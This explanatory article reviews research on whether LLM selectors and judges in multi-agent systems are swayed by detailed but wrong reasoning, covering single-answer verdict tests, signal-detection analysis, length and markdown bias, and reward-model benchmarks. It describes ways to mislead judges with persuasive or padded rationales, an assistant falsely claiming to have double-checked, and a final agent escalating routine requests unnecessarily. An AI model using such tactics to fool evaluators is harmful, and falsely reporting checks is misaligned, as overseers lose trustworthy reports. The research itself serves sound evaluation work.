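# Can a selecting model be misled by detailed but incorrect reasoning in multi-agent systems?

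## What a selecting model does, and what it means for one to be misled

Many AI systems put the same question to several language models, or to one model several times, and then report one answer. In these multi-agent systems, another language model, called the selecting model or selector, often determines the final answer. Researchers also call it a judge, an aggregator or a coordinator. It reads a set of candidates, each consisting of a proposed answer and a rationale (the written reasoning offered in support of that answer), and decides which answer the system reports.

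Controlled tests have shown that detailed but incorrect reasoning can mislead a selecting model. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Without an explanation, the models rejected 42.4 percent of the wrong answers on average. When the same answers came with a plausible justification, they rejected 29.7 percent. But two of the 14 models rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without one, and Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, found that some strong models judge short factual answers more accurately when they can read the reasoning behind them. The selection rule also matters. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*,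 point out that an error-prone judge is harmless if it can only break ties among acceptable answers, but dangerous if it can overturn a correct consensus.

### From several answers to one

Suppose a user asks for the capital of the country that hosted the 2022 World Cup. One candidate answers in three steps: Qatar hosted the tournament; the capital of Qatar is Dubai; so the answer is Dubai. A rival candidate writes only "Doha", which is correct. (The Dubai chain is an illustration from Zhang and colleagues, who argue for evidence-locked selection, in which a judge may overturn the most common answer only with support from retrieved documents.)

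The last step of the chain is valid, because if Qatar hosted the tournament and Dubai were its capital, the answer would be Dubai. But Dubai is in the United Arab Emirates, so the step starts from a false premise and reaches a wrong answer. A reader who only checks whether the conclusion follows from the step before it will miss the error. To catch it, the reader must know the capital of Qatar or look it up. The answer "Doha" comes with no steps to check, so confirming it requires the same fact.

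*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from question to reported answer into three phases. Models first generate candidates independently. They may then exchange answers and arguments, and repeat, adopt or revise what they read. Finally, a selection rule turns the candidates into one reported answer. Some systems skip the exchange. In those that include it, the exchange can settle the outcome before selection begins. For example, if the model that wrote "Doha" reads the chain of reasoning for "Dubai" and switches, the selector may never see the correct answer.

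The simplest selection rule is majority vote, which reports the answer that most candidates give and ignores their rationales. If the question is the capital of Qatar, two candidates that answer only "Doha" outvote one that argues for Dubai, however well written its argument is. The classic argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) restates for language models. If each candidate is correct with probability above one half and their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is correct approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows. For example, five independent candidates that are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority about 68 percent of the time. The independence assumption is weak for language models because they share much of their training data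 and often read one another's text, so many of them can make the same mistake with similar reasoning. If three of five models answer Dubai, majority vote reports Dubai.

A weighted vote can count some agents' answers more than others'. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a general form in which agent *i* proposes answer *o*ᵢ and has weight *w*ᵢ, perhaps based on its track record or stated confidence. The system reports the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight, still without using their rationales. If all the weights are equal, this is a majority vote. If one reliable agent has weight 3, its answer of "Doha" beats two answers of "Dubai" from agents with weight 1 each.

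A model can judge candidates in several ways. It may look at one candidate at a time and accept or reject it. If it accepts both the Dubai chain and "Doha", the system needs a further rule to choose between them. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees both together and names the better one, so it compares three connected sentences with a single word. In ranking, the judge puts the whole pool of candidates in order, and the system reports the top one or combines the order with a count of answers. In synthesis, the model reads all the candidates and writes the final answer itself, so it can merge them or give an answer that none of them proposed.

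The judge's instructions also matter. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) includes a selector prompt for multiple-choice questions, under which the selector must pick the candidate whose answer is best supported by its own written reasoning. The selector may not solve the problem itself, and it may mark a candidate down only by naming a specific defect, such as a step that does not follow or a factual claim that is wrong as written. Among candidates without defects, the most common answer wins, and ties go to the candidate with the most complete and explicit support. If the selector has learned the capital of Qatar, it can reject the Dubai chain at its second step. Otherwise it may find no defect there, while it could fault the bare "Doha" for offering no support. The ban on solving presumably keeps the selector's own wrong guesses out of the decision, but judging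 candidates on their written support makes detail a formal criterion.

### Locating the error

If a system reports Dubai when the correct answer is Doha, the error is a selection failure only if at least one candidate answer was Doha. If every candidate answer was Dubai or Abu Dhabi, the selector had nothing correct to choose, and a better selector would not have helped.

Oracle accuracy, the share of questions on which at least one candidate is correct, distinguishes the two situations. A rule that picks from the existing candidates cannot exceed it, and oracle accuracy minus the rule's reported accuracy is exactly the rate of selection failures. A synthesising model can in principle exceed it by writing a new answer, but then it is generating as well as selecting. In the medical experiments of Ji and colleagues, the gap was between 13 and 14 percentage points. However, they computed oracle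 accuracy from the models' initial responses, so the gap can include cases where a correct answer disappeared during the exchange.

Oracle accuracy overstates what a selector could achieve, particularly on multiple-choice questions. If eight candidates guess at random among four options, at least one will be correct about 90 percent of the time. A lucky guess counts as a correct candidate even if its rationale contains nothing that a selector could recognise as right. Ji and colleagues note that their correctness labels apply to the selected answer and do not certify the reasoning. Even a good selector therefore could not be expected to close the whole gap.

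Researchers isolate the effect of the selection rule by applying several rules to the same stored set of candidates, called a frozen candidate pool. If a system with a judge and a system with a vote each generated its own candidates, a difference in score might come from the candidates instead of the rule. Zhang and colleagues compared four selectors this way, including one that returns the first candidate, a majority vote, and a judge with full authority. Ji and colleagues applied their rules to 81,390 stored pools of eight candidates each.

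*DiscernBench* (2026) includes a smaller version of the same comparison. Its test cases ask whether a group of AI agents in an institution should cooperate with a request or escalate it. In one set-up, a model makes the final decision after reading three specialists' recommendations. Replacing this model with a majority vote generally reduced unnecessary escalation, which suggests that part of the tendency to escalate came from the final model. In one routine case, the model had given more weight to one specialist's concern than to the other two specialists' recommendations to cooperate. The vote could not decide cases in which all three specialists recommended different actions, and its scores exclude those cases.

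### Misled by detail as a causal claim

A frozen pool can show that the final step lost a correct answer, but not why. Suppose a pool contains four reasoning chains that end in "Dubai" and one correct answer, "Doha", and the selector reports Dubai. The detail of the chains may have influenced the choice, but so may their number.

Popularity is a serious rival explanation because models readily follow the majority. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) studied a panel of models that gave verdicts, saw one another's views and could then change their minds. Excluding the few cases in which the other members were evenly split, 260 of 270 changes (96.3 percent) went toward the majority. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) set up a debate about a faulty smartphone in which most agents favoured the wrong remedy, while software engineers had correctly diagnosed a software defect.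 A moderator read the arguments and made the final decision, and in every case tested it sometimes chose the majority's remedy. Because the agents also gave short justifications, this result alone does not show whether the moderator was swayed by the number of supporters or the quality of their arguments.

A selector may also defer to a role, which is a different error from being persuaded by incorrect reasoning. It might report Dubai because the "geography expert" said so, not because it found the chain of reasoning convincing. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) had an automated auditor follow 14,400 cases through six medical multi-agent systems. The auditor found that giving undue weight to a particular role distorted the reasoning in 28.76 percent of cases, and that an incorrect consensus suppressed a correct minority view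 in 5.11 percent. The auditor was itself a model, and when medical experts reviewed a sample of 400, most of its mistakes were false alarms.

A selector can also choose wrongly out of ignorance. If it does not know the capital of Qatar, it may pick Dubai at random, and it would have done so about as often without the reasoning chain. Ignorance can also make a selector more susceptible to detail, since a model that cannot check the answer has little besides the rationale to go on. Tu and colleagues doubt that such a model can assess the rationale reliably either, because checking several intermediate claims and the links between them is usually harder than checking one answer.

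"Misled by detail" is best understood as a causal claim, which can be tested by changing only the rationale. The question, the candidates' answers, the number of candidates giving each answer and their roles all stay fixed. The selector first chooses between a bare "Dubai" and a bare "Doha", then between "Dubai" with its reasoning chain and the same bare "Doha". If it picks Doha the first time and Dubai the second, and does so reliably over many such pairs, the chain caused the change. Popularity cannot explain the change because each answer had one candidate both times, and ignorance alone cannot explain it because the selector had the same knowledge both times.

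Tu and colleagues define the single-candidate version as a difference between two verdicts. Let *J*(*q*, *a*) be 1 if the judge accepts answer *a* to question *q* and 0 otherwise, and let *J*(*q*, *a*, *r*) be its verdict when it also reads the reasoning *r*. The effect of the reasoning is Δ*J* = *J*(*q*, *a*, *r*) − *J*(*q*, *a*). If *a* is wrong, a value of +1 means that the judge rejected the bare answer but accepted it with the reasoning. A value of −1 means that the judge accepted the bare answer but rejected it once the reasoning exposed the mistake, as the Dubai chain would for a judge that accepted "Dubai" until it read the second step.

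Cai and colleagues ran the single-candidate test on questions of varying difficulty. They attached deliberately wrong answers to 70 easy questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93.2 percent of the time. The judges rejected 84 percent of these wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 77 percent when they came with a persuasive one. The drop is smaller than on the harder questions, so knowing the subject seems to partly protect a judge from being misled.

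A single changed verdict is weak evidence that a model was misled, because models change their answers for many reasons. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) examined 2,436 cases in which a model changed its answer after seeing other models' answers without their reasoning. In 55.1 percent of them, the model also changed its answer when it was simply asked to reconsider on its own. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the patient's gender in medical questions changed a model's answer 14.9 percent of the time, but harmless rewording did so 14.1 percent of the time, so the first figure alone would overstate the model's sensitivity to gender. A test of rationales also needs to check that a detailed rationale has a larger effect than an irrelevant change to the text.

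Cai and colleagues made such a comparison. In one condition, they attached generic text that was worded like an explanation but said nothing specific to the question. Judges accepted 10 percent of the wrong answers with this text that they had called "definitely incorrect" when shown without an explanation, compared with 36 to 39 percent with a plausible explanation. Instability therefore accounts for some of the reversals but not most. The difference also suggests that the judges responded to support for the particular answer and not just to more words.

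A model that accepts a wrong answer would not necessarily choose it over a correct one. The explanations in this experiment also made the judges more lenient toward correct answers, by almost as much on average. If "Doha" came with a rationale as full as the Dubai chain, the two effects might roughly cancel, and the selector might choose no worse than it would without the explanations. The danger is greater when the wrong answer comes with three fluent steps of reasoning and the correct answer comes with none.

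## Judges that see the reasoning behind an answer

In the single-candidate test, a judge sees the same answer once without its reasoning and once with it. Tu and colleagues ran this test with ten judges on four sets of 500 questions. The questions came from Natural Questions (short factual questions), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GSM8K (school-level mathematics) and MATH500 (competition-level mathematics).

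For each question, a generator model wrote out its reasoning and then gave an answer. The judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct, and "uncertain" otherwise. A judge with mild doubts therefore counts as rejecting the answer, and the experiment measures whether reasoning moves the judge from "uncertain" to "certain".

### Short factual answers

In the main experiment, the generator was Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. It answered only 23.2 percent of questions from the Natural Questions benchmark correctly, so an ideal judge would have passed about that share of its answers. As a judge, Qwen3-8B passed 57.8 percent of the answers when it saw them without reasoning and 88.0 percent when the reasoning was included. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed fewer answers when it saw the reasoning, 18.8 percent compared with 43.0 percent without it.

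Pass rates include both correct and wrong answers, so they do not show how often a judge was fooled. Tu and colleagues also report "overconfidence", which they define as the share of wrong answers that a judge passes, but the printed figures fit a share of all answers. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the overconfidence figure is 38.2 percent. The correct answers it passed make up another 19.6 percent of all answers, and the two sum to exactly its pass rate of 57.8 percent. Dividing the overconfidence figure by the share of answers that were wrong, 76.8 percent, gives a false acceptance rate. The table gives the converted rates for six of the ten judges.

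| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, bare | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers accepted, bare | Correct answers accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58% | 74% | 94% | 94% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 75% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 91% | 56% |

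All seven judges that Tu and colleagues class as weak accepted more wrong answers when they could read the reasoning. One of them, GLM-4-Z1-32B, was the most accurate of all ten judges on bare answers, at 79.4 percent, but its accuracy fell to 52.8 percent when it could also see the reasoning. Evidently, a judge that is accurate on bare answers may not stay accurate when it reads the reasoning behind them.

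The verdicts on individual answers show the same thing. On 34.0 percent of all the answers, Qwen3-8B doubted a wrong answer when it saw the answer alone, then approved it after reading the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made this mistake on 0.6 percent of the answers, and on 16.6 percent it approved a wrong answer at first but withdrew its approval after reading the reasoning.

For one question, Qwen3-8B had to name the girl in Green Day's music video for "21 Guns". It answered "Amanda Kessel", but the reference answer is Lisa Stelly. Like the Dubai chain, its reasoning started from a false premise, placing the song on the wrong album, and then gave a consistent account of how Kessel came to appear in the video. Weak judges accepted the answer after reading this reasoning.

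The last two columns of the table make it less clear that strong judges read the reasoning carefully. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted far fewer wrong answers once it saw the reasoning, but it also stopped accepting many correct ones. Its overall agreement with the truth still rose, from 75.8 to 84.0 percent, because wrong answers were so common in this set. DeepSeek-V3.1's agreement rose from 63.4 to 76.2 percent, slightly below the 76.8 percent that a judge would have scored by replying "uncertain" to everything. On HotpotQA, where 26.6 percent of the answers were correct, seeing the reasoning reduced GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers from 21 to 16 percent, but it also reduced its acceptance of correct answers from 79 to 62 percent, and its overall agreement barely changed.

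GSM8K has the opposite imbalance. Qwen3-8B solved 94 percent of its problems, so a judge can score well by accepting every answer. When Qwen3-8B judged answers with their reasoning shown, its agreement rose from 75.2 to 94.6 percent, but it also accepted 26 of the roughly 30 wrong answers, up from 12 without the reasoning.

Tu and colleagues avoided this problem with a balanced sample, pairing 70 correct MATH500 answers with 70 wrong ones. Qwen3-8B accepted 37 of the 70 wrong answers without the reasoning and 59 with it. GPT-4o was nearly immune on these problems, but it also accepted more wrong answers when it could read the reasoning, 6 instead of 1.

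The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a side experiment, Qwen3-8B answered 36.6 percent of another set of Natural Questions correctly. When it judged its own answers, it passed 53.7 percent without seeing the reasoning and 61.7 percent with it. This 8-point rise is far smaller than the 30-point rise in the main experiment. The model passed 61.4 percent when it judged each answer immediately after writing it, so an indication that it was the author seems to have made little difference.

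### Reasoning from a stronger model

The strong judges' resistance depended on which model wrote the reasoning. Tu and colleagues repeated the test on six of the judges with answers and reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, a much larger model. All six accepted more answers when shown the reasoning, on both Natural Questions and GSM8K. This mostly helped on GSM8K, where nearly all the answers were correct. But on Natural Questions, where 46.4 percent were correct, GPT-4o's false acceptance rate rose from 17 to 87 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12 to 63 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted fewer of the correct answers, 78 percent instead of 92 percent.

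GPT-4o rejected 83 percent of these same wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3.1 when it saw them without reasoning. Adding the reasoning led it to accept answers it had rejected, so the difficulty of the questions alone does not explain its errors.

Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning is plausible and well structured even when it is wrong. *Variation in Verification* (2025) supports this with experiments comparing weak and strong generators. Wrong solutions by weak generators often contained surface errors, such as self-contradictions, that helped verifiers reject them. Stronger generators made fewer such errors. Their wrong solutions stayed consistent with their early mistakes, and verifiers accepted more of them.

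GPT-4o's verdicts on the other generators fit this account only loosely. Reading the reasoning slightly lowered its false acceptance rate for Qwen3-8B's answers, but raised it from 29 to 37 percent for the larger Qwen3-14B and from 32 to 38 percent for Qwen3-32B. The increase for DeepSeek-V3.1 was so much larger that something besides general capability may be involved, such as a particularly confident style.

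To find out which features of the reasoning matter, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into Qwen3-8B's reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. This broke the flow of the argument without changing its content. They used a set of Natural Questions for which 44.8 percent of the answers were correct. When the statements came at the beginning, Qwen3-8B's pass rate as a judge fell from 91.0 to 61.0 percent, about the same as with no reasoning at all (63.0 percent). GPT-4o's fell from 48.6 to 18.4 percent. Llama-3.1-8B's hardly changed, and it still passed 92.8 percent of the answers.

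They then made some of the inserted statements false, so that the Earth took 100 days to orbit the Sun. One false statement lowered most judges' pass rates a little further, but additional ones had no consistent effect. GPT-4o passed 13.4 percent with one false statement and 23.4 percent in the condition labelled as having all of them false. (The inserted text printed for that condition still contains a true statement about the Pacific Ocean and Mount Everest, so the intended progression may not have been exact.)

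Position mattered more. When the same true statements came at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-8B's pass rate was 86.0 percent and GPT-4o's was 39.2 percent. Tu and colleagues compare this to human readers, who may distrust a whole argument after an early mistake but forgive a late one. If judging models react the same way, a rationale that starts well and goes wrong near the end is especially likely to mislead them.

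These tests show that judges react to visible disruption, which is a weaker claim than saying that fluency persuades them. As a judge, DeepSeek-V3.1 passed only 1.0 percent of the answers when the true statements were inserted at the beginning. Since 44.8 percent of the answers were correct, it must have rejected almost all the correct ones. The published pass rates for the insertion tests do not separate correct answers from incorrect ones, so they cannot show whether any judge became better at finding mistakes.

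The whole study's implications for selecting models are limited because the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first and saw only one answer at a time. A selector that works through the problem, or that sees "Doha" next to "Dubai", might do better. The judges' baselines also varied oddly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 43.0 percent of Qwen3-8B's bare answers but only 11.8 percent of Qwen3-32B's, although more of Qwen3-32B's were correct. Comparisons within one generator's answers are therefore safer than comparisons across generators.

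### Accepting more, or discriminating less

A judge that accepts more wrong answers after reading explanations may have lowered its standard for all answers, or it may have become worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these two effects.

The theory assumes that the judge forms an impression of how right each answer looks and accepts every answer above some threshold. Correct answers look better on average, but some wrong answers look better than some correct ones. Discriminability, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions of correct and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A judge with a lower *c* accepts answers more readily.

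Both quantities follow from two rejection rates. Let *R*w be the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and *R*c the share of correct answers it rejects. Let *z*(*p*) be the point below which a proportion *p* of the standard normal distribution lies, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) ≈ 1. Then *d*′ = *z*(*R*w) − *z*(*R*c) and *c* = ½[*z*(*R*w) + *z*(*R*c)].

Suppose a judge sees 100 correct and 100 wrong answers without explanations, and accepts 84 of the correct ones and 50 of the wrong ones. With explanations, it accepts 69 of the wrong ones. How to interpret this increase depends on how many of the correct answers it accepts with explanations.

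| Situation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 84 | 50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| With explanations, lower threshold | 93 | 69 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| With explanations, poorer discrimination | 69 | 69 | 0 | −0.5 |

If the judge now accepts 93 correct answers, it separates correct from incorrect answers as well as before but accepts more of both. A stricter instruction could in principle restore the earlier acceptance rates. If it accepts only 69 correct answers, it can no longer tell correct answers from incorrect ones, and changing how strict it is would not help.

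By these formulas, the strong judges did less well on the Natural Questions results above than their agreement rates suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5's *d*′ was about 1.9 on bare answers and 1.6 with Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o went from 1.7 to 1.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 1.5 to 1.4. With only 116 correct answers in the sample, drops of this size could be noise, but there is no sign of a gain. The strong judges became stricter, which raised their agreement rates because most of the answers were wrong. Among the weak judges, Qwen3-8B fell from 1.02 to 0.65 and GLM-4-Z1-32B from about 1.5 to 0.9, so they became both more lenient and worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. With reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5's *d*′ fell from 2.6 to 0.4.

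In language models, the criterion and discrimination can change together. In experiments on people, changing the payoffs shifts the criterion but not the ability to detect the signal. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) tested whether a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, works the same way on its confidence in its own answers, and found that it changed both. People can lose discrimination too. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), they rated wrong answers as more plausible after reading a model's argument for them, and correct answers as less plausible after reading an argument for those. The second effect may arise because readers wonder why anyone would argue for something obvious.

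### Judging answers about images

Cai and colleagues built their experiment around this distinction. They selected 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models report things that are not there. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. The 14 judges gave each answer one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two lower verdicts counted as rejections.

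The answers came with one of three kinds of support. The first was the chain of reasoning GPT-5.4 mini produced with the answer. The second was a plain justification of 80 to 100 words, written afterwards. For the third, the same model rewrote the reasoning using one of 41 persuasion techniques, from expert endorsement to threats.

All three had nearly the same effect. The average rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 13.8 percentage points with the original reasoning, 12.7 points with the plain justification and 12.5 points with deliberate persuasion. Three models rated how much persuasive rhetoric each technique's texts contained: GPT-5.4 mini, which had written the texts and was also a judge; Qwen3-VL-32B, another judge; and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had no other part in the experiment. Their ratings did not correlate with how much each technique lowered the rejection rate. Threats,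 the technique rated highest for rhetoric, lowered it by 15.2 points, and a dense presentation of information, the one rated lowest, lowered it by 14.4. Agents that honestly explain a wrong answer can therefore mislead a judge about as much as an agent that is trying to persuade it.

Rejections of correct answers also fell, from 23.3 to 12.6 percent with plain justifications. Because the judges made fewer of these errors, their overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3 percent to between 56.4 and 56.7 percent. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would have missed most of the change.

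In signal detection terms, the average criterion moved toward acceptance by 0.39 with plain justifications and persuasion and by 0.45 with the original reasoning. Twelve of the 14 judges moved in this direction. Average discriminability (*d*′) rose by 0.04 to 0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. For plain justifications, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so the experiment is compatible with a modest loss or a modest gain. Judges also differed a good deal. With plain justifications, *d*′ fell by 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and rose by 0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

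The criterion shifted most in Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that reads images. When shown the original reasoning, it accepted 88 percent of the wrong answers, up from 59 percent, and 98 percent of the correct ones, up from 79 percent. Its *d*′ rose slightly even though it approved almost everything. On average, the open models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points, while the rate for four of the six proprietary models fell by between 4 and 13 points.

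The other two proprietary models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly more inclined to reject answers, by the same amount whether the explanation supported the answer or was generic filler, so the content of the support seems to have had no influence. GPT-5.6 Luna became better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but filler also improved its ability to do so. It was less resistant on a separate set of 120 questions about everyday scenes, where its rejection rate for wrong answers fell from 75.0 to 70.8 percent with explanations.

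That separate set also shows that the effect is not limited to explanations written by one model. The xAI model Grok 4.6 wrote the justifications, and the 12 judges tested rejected 57.5 percent of the wrong answers on average, down from 73.0 percent. When Cai and colleagues added a red box around the object that the answer named, the rate fell further, to 50.3 percent. The box correctly marked the object's location but had no bearing on whether the object was the right answer. Accurate but irrelevant evidence can evidently make a wrong answer more convincing.

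Explanations taken from another question in the same domain had the opposite effect. All 14 judges became much more likely to reject answers, and they rejected 54.0 percent of the correct ones. The judges could therefore detect whether an explanation supported the answer, but they were much worse at detecting whether the image supported the explanation. They did use the image, since replacing it with a blank one lowered discriminability in 40 of 44 comparisons.

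The experiment may understate the risk for selecting models because its main version showed the answer and the explanation as separate items, while a selector usually receives them as a single response ending with the answer. When Cai and colleagues merged them this way for six open models, explanations raised the ratings of wrong answers by 20 to 23 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 14 points in the separate format. However, the main results could also overstate the risk, because they come from judges with their own reasoning switched off or set to the lowest level. When the same six models reasoned before the verdict, the effect persisted but was somewhat smaller in most comparisons.

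A selector that compares two answers and picks the one that makes the better impression doesn't use a threshold. Under the usual assumptions of the theory, it chooses the correct answer with probability Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the judge in the example above, with *d*′ = 1, this is 76 percent, and it stays at 76 percent if explanations improve the impression of both answers equally. If only the wrong answer has an explanation, and it improves the impression by 0.5, the probability drops to Φ(0.5/√2), or 64 percent. The error rate therefore rises from 24 to 36 percent, even though the judge is as good as before at telling apart answers with the same kind of support. These figures are calculated from the theory and assume that the explanation affects the impression of the answer it accompanies.

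### When a long account arouses suspicion

More detailed reasoning does not always make a judge more likely to accept an answer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements. One user wanted an affordable French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. Each wrong recommendation failed exactly one requirement, and the judge always had a customer review that revealed the problem, in this case a complaint about an $80 meal. The recommendation came either with no account of how the assistant had reached it or with one of three increasingly detailed accounts. In the most detailed one, the assistant falsely claimed to have double-checked the requirement that the restaurant failed.

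The false claims rarely misled the judges, which rejected 99.3 percent of the wrong recommendations that came without an account and 100 percent of those with a detailed one, and nearly always named the right requirement. However, each step toward a more elaborate account raised the odds of wrongly rejecting a correct recommendation by about 44 percent. In the most susceptible judge, the rate of wrongful rejections rose from 58 to 96 percent. The effect was concentrated in the three open models and barely appeared in two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

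The way the evidence was presented caused some of the wrongful rejections. When the reviews did not say which restaurant they were about, judges gave this as the reason for about 60 percent of their wrongful rejections. Labelling the reviews removed that complaint and sharply reduced wrongful rejections, but some judges still rejected more correct recommendations as the account grew longer. Chen and colleagues suggest that each additional claim gives the judge one more thing to confirm, and that some judges treat whatever they cannot confirm as wrong.

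Both groups of judges could see the evidence, so its visibility alone cannot explain why these judges resisted false claims that swayed the image judges. The review states the problem in words, whereas a chart or scan has to be interpreted, and the image judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers even without an explanation. The instructions also differed, as Chen and colleagues told the judges that the assistant was sometimes wrong and that they should verify its claims. Either difference could account for the result. In the Dubai example, a selector given an encyclopedia line naming Doha as the capital of Qatar would be in the same position as the restaurant judges, and the three-step chain would probably not make it more likely to choose the wrong answer.

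## Judges that compare a plain correct answer with an elaborate wrong one

A judge that compares two answers can pick the wrong one because it looks better, even if the judge would have rejected that answer when shown it alone. To find out which features affect the choice, researchers use the paired test described earlier, but instead of a chain of reasoning they add length, formatting, a citation or a confident tone to one of the answers. If judges switch from a bare "Doha" to "Dubai" when the wrong answer cites an invented geography textbook, and the same happens across many such pairs, the citation is misleading them.

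Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) point out in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that a judge that rewards length goes wrong only when the worse answer is longer. If someone pads the correct answer, "Doha", instead, the same preference leads the judge to choose it. A judge that penalises length goes wrong only when the better answer is padded. A test that pads only the correct answers or only the wrong ones can therefore miss a bias or make it look like good judgement. Many tests also pad answers of equal merit, which reveals a preference but can't show whether it would outweigh a mistake in the answer.

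### Concise correct answers against detailed wrong ones

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of reward models on answers with real mistakes. A reward model gives each response a single score, which developers use to train language models and to pick the best of several candidates. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a one-sentence answer that correctly described Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, higher than the correct answer's.

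The benchmark repeats this comparison for about 1,300 prompts on general knowledge, code, mathematics and safety. The correct and wrong responses each come in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine pairs per prompt. "Hard accuracy" is accuracy on the three pairs in which the wrong response has the more elaborate style. On the general-knowledge prompts, a concise correct response averages 40 tokens (word fragments) and a detailed wrong one in plain text averages 406.

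Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models at the time, averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, but only 46.6 percent, slightly below chance, when the style favoured the wrong response. Length may not explain all of this drop, because GPT-4o produced the concise responses by summarising the detailed ones, which could remove useful content from the correct ones.

Researchers still use the benchmark, and *AdaJudge* (2026) evaluates reward models with the same nine comparisons. But the 2024 result concerns models that output only a score. Later studies of general language models as judges found that the preference for length varies between model families and has reversed in some recent models.

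### Padding between equally good answers

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the preference for length with 50 pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The shorter answers averaged 64 words, and the longer ones averaged 178, with more elaboration but no new facts. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no preference. Another 50 pairs compared the same content in markdown and in plain prose, with each pair shown in both orders.

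The table gives these scores for five judges. It also shows how the length score changed under two strategies for reducing bias: asking the judge to reason step by step, and a combined strategy described below.

| Judge | Length, simple prompt | Length, step by step | Length, combined strategy | Markdown, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 |
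| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | +0.68 |

The Llama and Gemini models preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude leaned toward shorter ones. Claude chose the shorter answer only six more times than the longer one across 50 pairs, which could easily be chance. In 16 of the pairs, the attempted expansion came out shorter than the original, so the longer answer was not always the padded one.

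Preferring a longer answer can also be reasonable. Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40 percent of their length and asked the judges to compare each with the full version. All five judges preferred the full version at least 88 percent of the time. They could therefore recognise completeness, but the Llama and Gemini models also preferred longer answers when the extra length added nothing.

Formatting had a larger effect than length on every judge except Llama, although GPT-4o's preference was small. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version every time. Markdown can make a technical answer easier to read, so some preference for it might be justified. However, two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57 percent of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73 to 97 percent of the same pairs. (One of the two people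 was Soumik, so this is a rough benchmark.)

The combined strategy asks the judge to reason step by step and to score each answer on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. It runs each comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and reports a tie if the verdicts disagree. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human preferences, the strategy raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people from 58.0 to 69.5 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.5 to 71.0 percent. Llama gained 4.5 points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed.

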